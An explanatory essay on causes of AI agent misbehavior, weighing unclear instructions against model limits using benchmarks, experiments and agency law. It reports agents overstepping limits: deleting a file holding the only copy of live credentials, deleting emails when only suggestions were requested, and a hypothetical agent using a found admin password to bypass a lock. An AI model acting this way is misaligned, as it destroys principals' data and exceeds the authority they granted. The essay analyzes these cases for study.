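# Unclear instructions and model limits as causes of AI agent misbehavior

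## What it means for a task to be underspecified

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks using tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. A person describes the task in ordinary words but doesn't choose each step. Agents sometimes fail at these tasks, and sometimes they do things nobody authorized, such as deleting files outside the job. People usually explain such behavior in one of three ways: the instructions or the limits of the agent's authority were unclear, the model lacked the skill, or the model had the skill but misjudged when to stop and ask. Each explanation calls for a different fix, but they are easy to confuse because a single bad run often fits more than one.

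Suppose a database administrator tells an agent to "delete the old backups", and two sets of files on the server fit that description. One is a year of nightly copies that newer copies have made redundant. The other is the archive of a billing system the company no longer runs, and it is the only copy of those records. The administrator means the nightly copies and has not thought about the billing archive in months.

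### How an agent works

The model only produces text. The harness is the software around it that runs its tool calls, manages its context and sets which actions need approval. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model proposes a command, a file edit or a call to another program, and the harness runs it and returns the result, until the turn is over. Some harnesses require a person to confirm every action, and others run everything unattended. The trace is the recorded sequence of reasoning, actions and results in one run.

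Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing a model together with its harness, the software around it. Ji and colleagues ran the same model, Codex-5.1-mini, in two harnesses, and it asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in one and 10.5% in the other. They suspect, but have not tested, that the first harness makes asking an obvious option. When a model doesn't ask, its harness may be part of the reason.

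The principal is the person or organization on whose behalf the agent acts. The term comes from agency law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) describes an agent as acting for a principal and subject to the principal's control. An AI agent can have several principals at once. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lists Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the end users as principals. The administrator might want a deletion that the company deploying the agent has forbidden.

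### Failing to finish and overstepping

If the agent leaves the nightly copies on the disk, it has not finished the task. If it deletes the billing archive, it has overstepped its authority boundary, the line between what the principal has and has not allowed. Either failure can easily happen without the other. For example, the agent can delete both sets, free the disk space and truthfully report that the old backups are gone.

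*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a test very similar to this case. A user asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to tidy a directory with five files: two pieces of trash, two project files, and an old settings file that holds the only copy of a live system's credentials. Claude Code deleted all five, and the automatic check for task success passed because the trash was gone. The paper defines an action as "overeager" when the request does not authorize it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something on the machine or reads from a listed sensitive location. The definition covers only actions, not intentions, and applies whether or not the task gets done. *SNARE* (2026), a later study of the same behavior, also observes that tests scoring only completion count such runs as successes.

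Ji and colleagues score the two outcomes separately. After each run, a program compares the system's state before and after, and checks whether the agent took the intended action, whether it touched a wrong object, and whether it did more than the job needed. A run is a "safe success" if the agent took the intended action and committed neither violation. If the agent did none of these things, they record "under-completion". They don't call this a plain failure, because stopping is often the right response to a vague and dangerous request.

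Human agency law has long had to determine what an agent may do when its instructions don't specify. Under the Restatement's rule, quoted in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), an agent has authority to take the acts the principal designates or implies, plus acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. For example, a driver taking a package across the country may buy gasoline but not sell a house. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, adds that the agent must interpret instructions as the principal would wish at the time the agent acts. By this standard, the administrator's silence about the billing archive is not permission to delete it if a reasonable reader in the agent's position could tell that the instructions did not cover the archive.

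The analogy has limits, since *AI Agents are not ready* argues that AI systems do not fit the legal role of agent, partly because control over them is spread across model weights, prompts, tools, filters and harness. This is a serious problem for deciding who is liable, but less of one for deciding what an instruction permits. Benchmark researchers do something similar in practice when they write down beforehand what the agent may touch. Their reading of the instruction can be wrong, and Ji and colleagues concede that the minimal scope is debatable for a few of their tasks.

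A principal can also set the boundary explicitly. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, calls for an agreed "scope of autonomy" that specifies which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. Under the spec, the agent should stay within that scope even when an action outside it seems to benefit the user.

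### What a task can leave open

No instruction covers every detail. Sitkoff (2013), writing about human agents, notes that a principal can rarely spell out what to do in every future circumstance. The administrator, for example, has not said in what order to delete the files, and does not care. A task is therefore usefully called underspecified only when its instructions and available context leave open a choice that matters to the principal. Filling in the other details is the agent's job, and OpenAI, in a March 2026 account of its approach, expects agents to do this while controlling their effects on the world.

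*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of information gap: missing, ambiguous and contradictory information. Information is missing if the administrator says to delete backups past the cutoff date but never gives the date. "The old backups" is ambiguous because two sets fit that description. The information is contradictory if the administrator says to delete everything from 2024 but the company's retention policy requires keeping it, so the agent cannot satisfy both. Even a trivial omission can make a competent agent fail. Anthropic describes test tasks that call for a script without specifying where to save it, although the grader looks in one particular place.

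A task can also leave authority unclear. Suppose the administrator names the nightly folder exactly, but the security team has locked it. The agent now knows what the administrator wants, but not whether the job includes removing the lock or whether the administrator could authorize that. More facts about the files would not help, because the agent is missing a permission.

The other two explanations place the fault in the agent. A capability limit is the cause when the agent has all the information and permission it needs and tries to do the task, but still fails. A judgment failure occurs when the agent guesses or presses on though it could have noticed the gap in its instructions and asked, checked or stopped. OpenAI makes a similar distinction between misunderstanding a task (the user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files) and execution errors, where the assistant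 understands the task but makes a mistake. But "misunderstanding" covers both underspecification and judgment failure, because the user may have been too vague, the assistant may have failed to ask when it should have, or both.

### The backups, diagnosed

Suppose first that both sets of files are in one folder, named in the same style, and the agent has no way to tell them apart. The agent deletes everything. A careful human contractor would probably have done the same. The fault lies in the instruction and its context, because nothing indicated to the agent that the instruction was ambiguous.

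If the folder also contained a note reading "billing archive, only copy, keep", the request would be just as vague, but the context would settle the choice, so the task would no longer be underspecified under the definition above. If the agent deletes the archive without opening the note, it failed to check, which is a judgment failure. If it opens the note and misreads it, that looks more like a capability limit. The disk ends up in the same state either way, so telling the two failures apart requires reading the trace.

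In another version of this case, there is no note, the two sets are in separate folders, and the agent can send the administrator a clarifying question, meaning one whose answer would settle the open choice. The agent remarks in its trace that two folders match, then picks the older one and deletes it without asking. The instruction was unclear and the agent's judgment was poor. A few more words from the administrator or one question from the agent would have prevented the loss. Whether a question is worth the interruption depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do, and losing the only copy of a company's billing records does a lot. If the agent had happened to pick the nightly copies, it would have deleted the right folder, but its judgment would have been just as bad. Trinh and colleagues criticize ordinary benchmarks for this reason, because they score a lucky guess the same as a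 question.

Next, the administrator writes, "Delete the nightly copies from before January and leave the billing archive alone." The agent gets the date filter wrong. If the filter matches nothing, the agent fails to finish the task. If it matches too much, the agent also deletes this week's copies, overstepping through incompetence. Both failures reflect limited capability, so overstepping alone is not evidence of bad judgment. An unfinished task doesn't necessarily indicate low skill either, because an agent that stopped to ask about the two folders would also have left the disk full.

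The locked folder is harder to classify. Suppose the agent finds an administrator password in a configuration file, removes the lock and deletes exactly the right files. If nobody had mentioned locks, it was unclear whether the agent was allowed to remove one, though the lock was a fairly strong hint that it wasn't, and the agent could have stopped there. If the administrator had written "do not get around any locks", the agent violated an explicit limit, and a clearer instruction could hardly have helped.

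### A test of cause

Identifying the cause of a failure from a single trace takes a good deal of interpretation. Experiments can provide better evidence. Researchers can complete the instruction while keeping the agent the same, and if some failures disappear, the gap in the instruction was contributing to them. They can then keep the instruction the same and change the agent to test whether the agent's limits contribute too.

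Ji and colleagues take 69 tasks in software operations and write 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clear the intended action is, how precisely the wording identifies the target ("the old one" may match several candidates) and how far a mistake would spread. The environment, the tools and the correct action stay the same across the versions of each task. Naming the right folder, for example, removes the ambiguity but also saves the agent the work of finding it, so some of the improvement from exact wording may come from the task being easier.

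Changing the agent makes the cause of a failure harder to identify. Ji and colleagues also run three models in one harness, but two models can differ in both skill and readiness to ask, so a lower failure rate does not show which difference mattered. The full-information condition, in which the experimenters supply every missing detail at the start, helps because any failures that remain cannot come from missing details. Trinh and colleagues add a condition in which the details are missing but the agent can ask for them. An agent that succeeds when given the details but fails when it could have asked for them has a problem more with judgment than with the underlying work. For overstepping, a complete instruction has to include the limits on what the agent may do as well as the facts, because an agent told which folder holds the nightly copies still does not know whether it may break a lock.

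### Why shares of blame need not add up

Even a clean experiment does not yield a tidy division of blame. Here are some invented failure rates for an agent on one set of tasks:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Vague task | 60% | 40% |
| Clear task | 30% | 5% |

With the weak model and vague tasks, the misbehavior rate is 60%. Clear instructions alone lower it by 30 percentage points, and a stronger model alone lowers it by 20. Together they lower it by 55, which is 5 more than the sum of their separate effects. The share attributed to each change therefore depends on the order in which they are counted. Clear instructions account for 30 points if counted first and 35 if counted second, while the stronger model accounts for 20 if counted first and 25 if counted second. Averaging the two orders attributes 32.5 points to clear instructions and 22.5 to the model. This is a reasonable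 convention, but other ways of dividing the 55 points are also consistent with the data.

The extra five points come from runs that need both repairs. If neither repair breaks a run that used to work, at least 5 runs in every 100 must be of this kind. Perhaps 30 runs need clearer instructions, 20 need the better model, and 5 need both. Or perhaps 20 need clearer instructions, 10 need the better model, 10 need either one, and 15 need both. Both breakdowns include 5 more runs that fail regardless, and both produce the same table. In the second, naming a single cause would be arbitrary for 25 of the 60 failures.

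The mix of tasks matters at least as much. If the rates stay the same but only one task in ten is vague, the weak model fails 33% of the time. Clarifying every instruction would cut that by 3 percentage points, while switching to the stronger model would cut it by 24.5. Unclear instructions go from being the bigger problem to a minor one only because fewer tasks are vague. At these rates, clarifying instructions helps more than switching models only when more than about 71% of tasks are vague. The share of failures attributed to unclear instructions also varies across real sets of tasks. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gave each failed run a single root-cause label. Underspecified intent accounted for 33% of failures in a set of retail customer-service tasks, 19% in cloud-incident work, and none in a set of open-ended web and file tasks. Because each run got only one label,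 these counts can't show when a run needed two repairs.

The share of failures that clearer instructions would remove also depends on the model. In the one-in-ten mix, it is about 9% for the weak model and about 41% for the strong model. The strong model's share is higher because it has fewer other failures, not because it handles vague instructions worse.

People tend to call whatever they can change "the main cause", so the answer depends on who is asking. The administrator can name the folder but cannot retrain the model. The model's developer can train it to ask, but has no control over how administrators write. Whoever maintains the harness can require approval before any deletion. An approval step would have given the administrator a chance to save the billing archive, and also this week's nightly copies in the version where the agent got the date filter wrong.

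## The view that unclear instructions are the main cause

On the view that unclear instructions are the main cause, most reported misbehavior is the predictable result of people saying too little, and the remedy is to give more detailed instructions. People leave out much of what they want, so several behaviors fit their words and the agent has to choose one. If nothing the agent can observe favors the behavior the principal had in mind, it will sometimes choose a wrong one, and a more capable model would do no better.

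### The argument step by step

People often leave things out of their instructions. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that linguists treat underspecification as a common feature of human language. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents and found that 56% of the first instructions omitted at least one requirement that later proved necessary. That figure doesn't measure how much of what people wanted was left out.

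Sometimes the person giving an instruction knows what it leaves out but doesn't think to say it. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of someone at a medical appointment who says "turn on Do Not Disturb" but may still want emergency contacts to get through. In other cases the person doesn't know the missing information. Liu and colleagues describe a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks the agent to add a module that retries the timed-out payments, unaware that most of them have already gone through. An agent that does exactly this will charge customers twice.

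Instructions usually allow many courses of action. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) considers a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. The user has not said which platform to use, what to sell, which customers to approach or how to market to them. Thousands of different businesses would satisfy the instruction, including some the user would be ashamed of.

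An agent that asked about every detail left open would be useless. Kolt notes that even among humans, requests for clarification burden the principal and can undermine the point of delegating. Asking also works only if the principal knows the answer, and the shop owner doesn't. So the agent will often have to choose by itself.

Some of those choices will be wrong however skilled the agent is. If two readings of an instruction are equally likely given everything the agent can observe, an agent that acts without finding out more will be wrong half the time. If the most likely reading has probability *p*, an agent that guesses cannot be right more often than that. A better model may be better at working out which reading is most likely, but it cannot raise *p* without new information. Small uncertainties also add up. An agent that makes ten independent choices, each with a 90% chance of matching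 what the principal wants, gets all ten right only about 35% of the time.

### An older meaning of the word

Machine learning researchers were already using "underspecification" for a related problem in training. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied pipelines, which are procedures that train a model and then test it on held-out data (examples from the same source that it did not train on). They call a pipeline underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on this test. Something arbitrary, such as the random numbers that training starts from, then determines which model it returns.

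Their simplest case is a standard model of an epidemic. It divides a population of *N* people into susceptible (*S*), infected (*I*) and recovered. The number of infected people changes at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = *β*(*S*/*N*)*I* − *I*/*D*

where *β* is how fast the disease spreads and *D* is how long a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so *S*/*N* is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate *β* − 1/*D*. Data from this period reveal that difference and nothing else about the two numbers.

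Suppose one invented disease has a transmission rate *β* of 1.25 per day and an infectious period *D* of 1 day, and another has *β* = 0.35 per day and *D* = 10 days. Cases of both grow at 0.25 per day early on, so both fit the early case counts equally well. But about 2% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with about 36% at the peak of the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the forecast peaks differed by orders of magnitude depending on the value of *D* at which the fitting procedure started.

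They found the same pattern in large neural networks. In one case they trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training. The models performed similarly on the standard test, but their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data.

An underspecified prompt differs from the underspecification in the retina case. There, the developers' data and tests left some of the model's behavior open, and chance settled it once, before anyone used the model. A prompt is underspecified when the user leaves something out, and the user could often fix that by adding a sentence. The 2020 results are therefore not evidence that vague prompts make agents fail, but they do suggest why two models with equal benchmark scores might behave differently when given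 the same vague prompt. Where the prompt leaves something open, each model's behavior depends on habits from training that the developers may never have tested.

### How well models guess

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, studied ambiguity using a very simple task. They asked people and language models to label sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon" as X or Y. The correct label could depend on either of two features, such as whether the sentence mentioned an animal or whether it mentioned an outdoor place. Both groups got two labeled examples consistent with both possibilities, and an instruction that named the relevant feature or had that word blanked out.

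With the word blanked out, people and many of the models scored about 50%, the same as guessing. With the word supplied, people were perfect on all but one of the six tasks, and OpenAI's best model of the time came close. But when the relevant feature was whether the sentence contained a negation, people scored 100% even without the word, perhaps because negation stands out to them. The models showed no such tendency. Whether an omission makes an instruction unclear therefore depends partly on what the writer and the reader both take for granted.

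In a second experiment, Tamkin and colleagues gave models up to twenty labeled examples, one at a time, and compared the results with an ideal learner that makes the best possible use of each example. The ideal learner performs at chance until the examples rule out one of the two features, and is always right after that. This is true by construction, but it illustrates this section's view, because no amount of skill helps until a feature is ruled out. Skill mattered a great deal after that point, and all the models did considerably worse than the ideal learner. Further training on just 272 ambiguous examples brought an ordinary model level with one of the best, while training on unambiguous versions of the same examples had no effect. So models can learn to handle ambiguity better, but only as far as the information they are given allows.

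These models are now several generations old, and real prompts leave out much more than one word. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products for sale. They wrote prompts that each stated 10 of the 20, then checked how often three models met each requirement when the prompt stated it and when it didn't.

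Omitting a requirement lowered the models' accuracy on it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, the model met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. Models reliably guessed 70.7% of requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of conditional ones, such as reminding users about visas if they are going abroad. The prompt's writer can also easily miss conditional requirements, since a few ordinary test inputs may never trigger them.

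Successful guesses could fail after a model update. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3, and found that performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. Someone who had relied on that habit would have found their product changed even though their prompt was the same. This is a good reason to write down important requirements, but it poses a problem for the view that unclear instructions are the main cause, because the change came from the model update.

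Adding requirements to a prompt can also make models less likely to follow each one. The models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Those failures cannot come from missing details, so by the definitions used here they are capability limits. Yang and colleagues used an automatic search to choose which requirements to state and which to leave to the model's default behavior. This raised accuracy by 3.8% with prompts more than 40% shorter. Newer models may well handle longer lists. The main experiments also tested single pieces of text, without tools, so they provide evidence about unmet requirements but hardly any about overstepping.

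### Why no contract is complete

Economists and lawyers studied incomplete instructions long before language models existed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, start from a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible circumstance. Such a contract would align the agent perfectly with the principal, but in practice nobody can write one. People cannot foresee every circumstance, and drafting terms for the ones they do foresee may cost more than it is worth. Courts cannot verify some facts. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Even a seemingly complete order for a hundred pounds of peas at a fixed price omits what both sides would expect if a hurricane destroyed the crop.

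Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example, taken from earlier work on AI safety, is a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. After training, a vase appears in its path, and the robot knocks it over because nothing in its reward concerns vases. A human mover whose contract also doesn't mention vases walks around it, because she knows that if she breaks it she may have to pay for it, may lose future work or may feel ashamed. Her contract has implied terms, obligations that custom and law add to what the parties wrote. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that gaps in an AI system's reward are routine and largely unavoidable, and conjecture that any robust solution will need systems that can consult such outside norms.

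They were writing about reward functions, which designers set before or during training, but most of the reasons for leaving gaps apply just as well to typed instructions. The contrast between the robot and the mover is harder to apply, because a language model has learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who know not to break vases. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a law article, argues that language models are superb at recovering the missing terms of human-written contracts. If that skill extends to everyday instructions, ignorance of the norm rarely explains why an agent breaks something valuable.

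The example also supports the view less than it first seems to. The mover's contract had the same gap as the robot's reward, but she did not break the vase. Unlike the robot, she had the ability and the motive to fill the gap sensibly.

### The duty to stay within authority

Under the common law of agency, an agent must follow lawful instructions and act only within the authority the principal has granted. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, who observes that an agent may use its power for a narrower range of purposes than it is able to. For example, having a password that opens a whole server does not authorize an agent to change everything on it.

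An agent can exceed its authority without doing any damage. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, describe a user, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent archives and deletes several itself. The deleted emails turn out to be promotions of no value to her, but she had only asked for suggestions. In traditional software, permission settings define precisely what a program may do. AI agents receive much of their authority through ordinary sentences, which Zhang and colleagues describe as inherently ambiguous. But Emily's request was fairly clear, so the view that unclear instructions are the main cause of misbehavior has trouble explaining cases like hers.

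Human agents also work from instructions that are, in Kolt's words, "often, if not always, ambiguous or open to interpretation". Courts interpret incomplete instructions using rules such as the Restatement's standard of reasonable interpretation, and sometimes the agent must ask for clarification. Kolt expects AI agents to need comparable rules, and discusses making their discretion subject to a duty of loyalty to the user and training them to be uncertain about the user's goals, which would make them more likely to ask.

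Agency law applies to software only by analogy. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on the subject, holds that a computer program cannot be an agent. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) points out that this line of work relies on the common law and neglects civil law and other traditions. Still, as *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) emphasizes, agency law can judge whether an agent had authority for an act the principal never specified, so an act is not authorized just because the instructions don't mention it.

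This view explains unfinished work better than it explains overstepping. If "the old backups" could equally well mean either of two folders, an agent that picks one to delete will be wrong half the time. But it can also leave both alone and report back, which leaves the task unfinished but keeps the agent within its authority on either reading. The argument that some guesses must be wrong applies to overstepping only when the agent has no sign that a second reading exists, or when waiting would itself do harm.

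### Whether incompleteness explains the failures

Another problem is that if no instruction is ever complete, as the view assumes, then successful runs began with incomplete instructions too, so incompleteness alone cannot explain why other runs failed. Similarly, a fire investigator would not explain a house fire by the presence of oxygen, because oxygen also surrounds houses that don't burn.

This view mistakenly treats every incomplete instruction as an underspecified task. A perfect agent would have to guess only when the context leaves an important choice open, which is much less common. Liu and colleagues judged that 52% of the useful requirements users added later in their sessions could have been inferred from the project. In the checkout example, the payment records show that the timed-out order has already gone through, so an agent that reads them doesn't need to guess. The researchers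 built 64 tasks in which the missing requirements could be inferred this way, and eight leading models had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower than when they started with full specifications. The researchers traced most of the failures to poor use of the available evidence, such as never opening the relevant record. Fuller instructions would have helped those models a great deal, but so would checking the evidence they already had.

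A defender of the view can reply by blaming particular gaps in instructions instead of incompleteness in general. Only some instructions fail to name the target, so this gap, unlike incompleteness in general, could explain why only some runs fail. Ji and colleagues found that unclear targets were the dominant source of actions on the wrong object. They call underspecification "one of the core causes" of incidents such as the deletion of the company PocketOS's production database. The differences Yang and colleagues found between format and conditional requirements also support this reply, because they show that some omissions are much riskier than others.

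Some of the risky gaps also take very little effort to close. Spelling something out is worthwhile when the effort is less than the chance of a wrong guess multiplied by the resulting loss. Suppose the administrator needs ten seconds to type the folder's name, and without it the agent would delete the wrong folder once in a hundred times. If reconstructing the billing records would then take 50 hours, the expected loss is half an hour, or 180 times the effort of preventing it. Specifying the order in which to delete the files would take about as long and save nothing.

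I think this narrower claim is right as advice, but it doesn't establish a main cause. Whether unnamed targets cause most failures depends on how often people leave targets unnamed and on what else goes wrong, and we can't work that out from contract theory or the law of agency. The advice also works better for some gaps in instructions than for others. The administrator doesn't have to remember the billing archive, because naming the nightly folder excludes everything else. But the shop owner would first have to realize that a payment can succeed and still time out.

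## The view that model limits are the main cause

On the view that model limits are the main cause, agents fail mostly because they can't yet do the work. Even with a complete brief, they often return something broken or half finished, and they do so more often on longer or more complicated jobs, even when the instructions are just as clear. Rewording the request would then help only a little, and the remedy is a better model.

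### Low scores on complete briefs

Several benchmarks try to give the agent everything it needs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, most of them past freelance jobs, such as animated advertisements, floor plans and product designs. The professional who had done each job supplied the brief and input files, and the researchers asked for anything missing. The median project had taken 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

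When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. A year later, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Scale Labs leaderboard with 21.25%, which means it still failed almost four projects in five. GPT-6 Astra was about one project behind at 20.83%.

Mazeika and colleagues also analyzed the evaluators' written reasons in roughly 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents. They found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. A deliverable could have several faults. Some agents submitted videos of about 8 seconds instead of the 8 minutes specified in the brief, and others drew a house that looked different from each angle. A clearer brief would hardly have prevented either mistake. Many agents also couldn't check their own work, especially when that meant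 inspecting a building design or playing a game.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of professional computer work, with 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. Experts submitted projects they had already completed, engineers tried out the tasks, and other experts checked that each one came with enough context. When the benchmark launched in June 2026, the strongest combination, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness, passed fewer than half of the easiest tasks and under 10% of the hardest. By about the start of October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 38.2% overall on Snorkel AI's leaderboard.

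The third benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), tests agents on long desktop computer tasks in which work in one application depends on work in another. According to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), its 108 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours, and a simulated user answers when a task calls for personal information or authorization. Only a perfect final score counts as a success. The best result around the start of October was 44.33%, from Claude Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting with up to 500 steps. The same model scored 33.01% at the medium setting, so some of the failures seem to depend on how much the model reasons. However, the second-highest setting did barely better than medium, so part of the difference may be noise.

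### One job made harder in steps

These benchmarks differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show what makes a task hard. Lovin and Wallsten (2025), in *From Simple to Impossible*, instead tested four versions of one request, to get data on fiber broadband in Iowa from a US government website. They ran each of six computer-use models 25 times on each version, except for one model that was no longer available for the last version.

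| Request | Complete success |
|---|---|
| Click "Download" and get the most recent data | 52% |
| Get the most recent data | 46% |
| Get all the data | 0% |
| Get the data and work out how many locations gained fiber each year from December 2022 to December 2024 | 0% |

Leaving out the download button lowered success by an estimated 8.6 percentage points, but the effect was not statistically significant. On a looser measure that also counts partial progress, requiring several years of data lowered success by 24 points, and requiring an analysis lowered it by another 37. Lovin and Wallsten conclude that agents need better capabilities more than they need better prompts.

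The results don't fully support that conclusion. When asked for "all the fiber data for Iowa", agents fetched only the latest release in most runs, which is a possible reading of the request. When the last request gave dates, agents downloaded all three years in at least 55% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time. Unclear wording therefore seems to explain part of what looked like a capability limit. The experiment can't show how much, because every version that named the years also called for an analysis.

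Failures in the analysis itself are harder to attribute to the wording of the instructions. No model wrote a script to process the files, and Gemini's tools could only browse the web. Results on the first request also support the view that model limits are the main cause, since Claude 3.5 failed outright in 76% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 4% with the same instruction.

Many of the errors were simple. Claude 3.5 would select Iowa from a menu and then try to scroll down the page without closing the menu, which changed the selection to Louisiana. This is a faulty tool call, an action that doesn't have its intended effect. Other models made errors about the state of the data. They failed to detect that a download had succeeded, so they downloaded the same file again.

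### How errors compound

Suppose an agent has perfectly clear instructions for a job of *n* steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and one failed step ruins the result, the whole job succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes a 100-step job about 37% of the time, while one that is 99.9% reliable completes it about 90% of the time. For a 500-step job, these rates fall to less than 1% and about 61%.

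The same arithmetic suggests why small improvements in a model can matter a lot. With a 99% chance of success at each step, an agent has an even chance of finishing a job of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693 steps. The research organization METR measures something similar. According to *Work Agents* (2026), METR rates each task by how long it takes human experts and estimates the task length at which an agent reaches a given success rate.

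In practice, steps are not independent, because agents can recover from errors. A coding agent that runs the tests after each change may see that something broke and fix it. If 1% of steps go wrong but the agent repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of steps leave lasting damage, and a 100-step job succeeds about 90% of the time. In the Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update on Remote Labor Index, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a second agent reviews each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revises it. The center reports that this improves results but gives no figure.

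One error can also cause others. *Staying on Task* (2026) describes an agent that reconciles 20,000 lines of invoices against purchase orders. If it drops one invoice, it may apply every later decision to the wrong record. On a pass-or-fail test, this failure counts the same as a single wrong entry, but the company has far more to repair.

On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rate did not fall as the time a human would need increased. Agents failed at some work that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music, but finished some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. This counts against the claim that longer jobs fail more often, but it is compatible with the broader view that model limits are the main cause of misbehavior, since a single step the agent can't do is enough to make a short project fail.

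### Losing track of the instructions

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. On a long job the harness often has to shorten the record of earlier steps, and a summary may leave out something important. In Lovin and Wallsten's experiment, a separate copy of each Claude and Gemini model condensed that model's history after every five responses. Claude 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then kept downloading years of data they already had. The condensing may have caused this, but the experiment didn't test whether it did.

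Dropping a restriction from a summary can be dangerous, whereas a missing fact usually wastes time. If the administrator writes "leave the billing archive alone" and a later summary omits that sentence, the agent may delete the archive even though the instruction was clear. The error then comes partly from the model that wrote the summary and partly from the harness, which didn't keep the original.

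Models can also mishandle information that is still in their context. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* describes an experiment in which 15 models received the same instructions either all at once or in pieces over several turns, from a simulated user. In one math problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes, so he needs 5 hours to have 60. A model that answers before it is told about the melting will answer 3 hours, and then has to abandon that answer when the user mentions the melting.

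Models' average scores were 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces over several turns. When models got all the pieces at once as a list, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so most of the drop came from spreading out the instructions rather than from information lost in splitting them.

The researchers next measured losses in aptitude and reliability separately. They ran each model ten times on each instruction and defined aptitude as the 90th-percentile score, roughly how well the model does on a good run. Unreliability was the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. For example, a model that always scores close to 60 out of 100 has a problem with aptitude, while one that averages 60 but ranges from 30 to 90 can do the task well but often doesn't. Giving the instructions in pieces did most of its damage to consistency, raising unreliability by 112% while lowering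 aptitude by 16%.

This is only partly evidence for model limits. The simulated user eventually supplied everything the models needed, and they still failed, which fits the definition of a capability limit. But the models also answered too early and then relied on their own wrong guesses, which looks more like poor judgment about when to wait or ask. Reminders helped GPT-4o, which averaged 59.1% on four of the tasks when the instructions came in pieces, 76.6% when the user also restated everything at the end, and 93.0% when it had the full instruction from the start. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the tasks didn't involve acting on a live system.

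Much newer models are still inconsistent, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

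Part of this drop is expected, since four independent tries with a 97% success rate all succeed only about 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the test from questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong, so its error rates are probably higher than in everyday use. The test contains single questions and no agent runs. Still, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which an agent needs when it works from screenshots.

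### What happened when researchers repaired a benchmark

Results on software tasks are harder to reconcile with this view. In SWE-Bench Pro, agents must make substantial changes to real programs, and hidden tests check the results. Deng and Da (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, reported scores below 45%, even though people had checked the tasks and added context to make them solvable. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, later reviewed the 731 public tasks and repaired or removed 480.

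In 141 of those, the hidden tests required something missing from the instructions. In one task, the instructions were to use the name of an app's folder as a fallback. Two agents reported "Sample.app", but the test accepted only "Sample". A careful engineer could have made the same mistake. Most of the other repairs fixed the grading software or the test environment, so neither the instructions nor the agent was at fault. To check a rewritten instruction, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task had to solve the task using only the new text.

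Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the revised set and 98% of a harder group of 51. The best agents now rarely fail on these tasks, which have clear instructions and sound tests.

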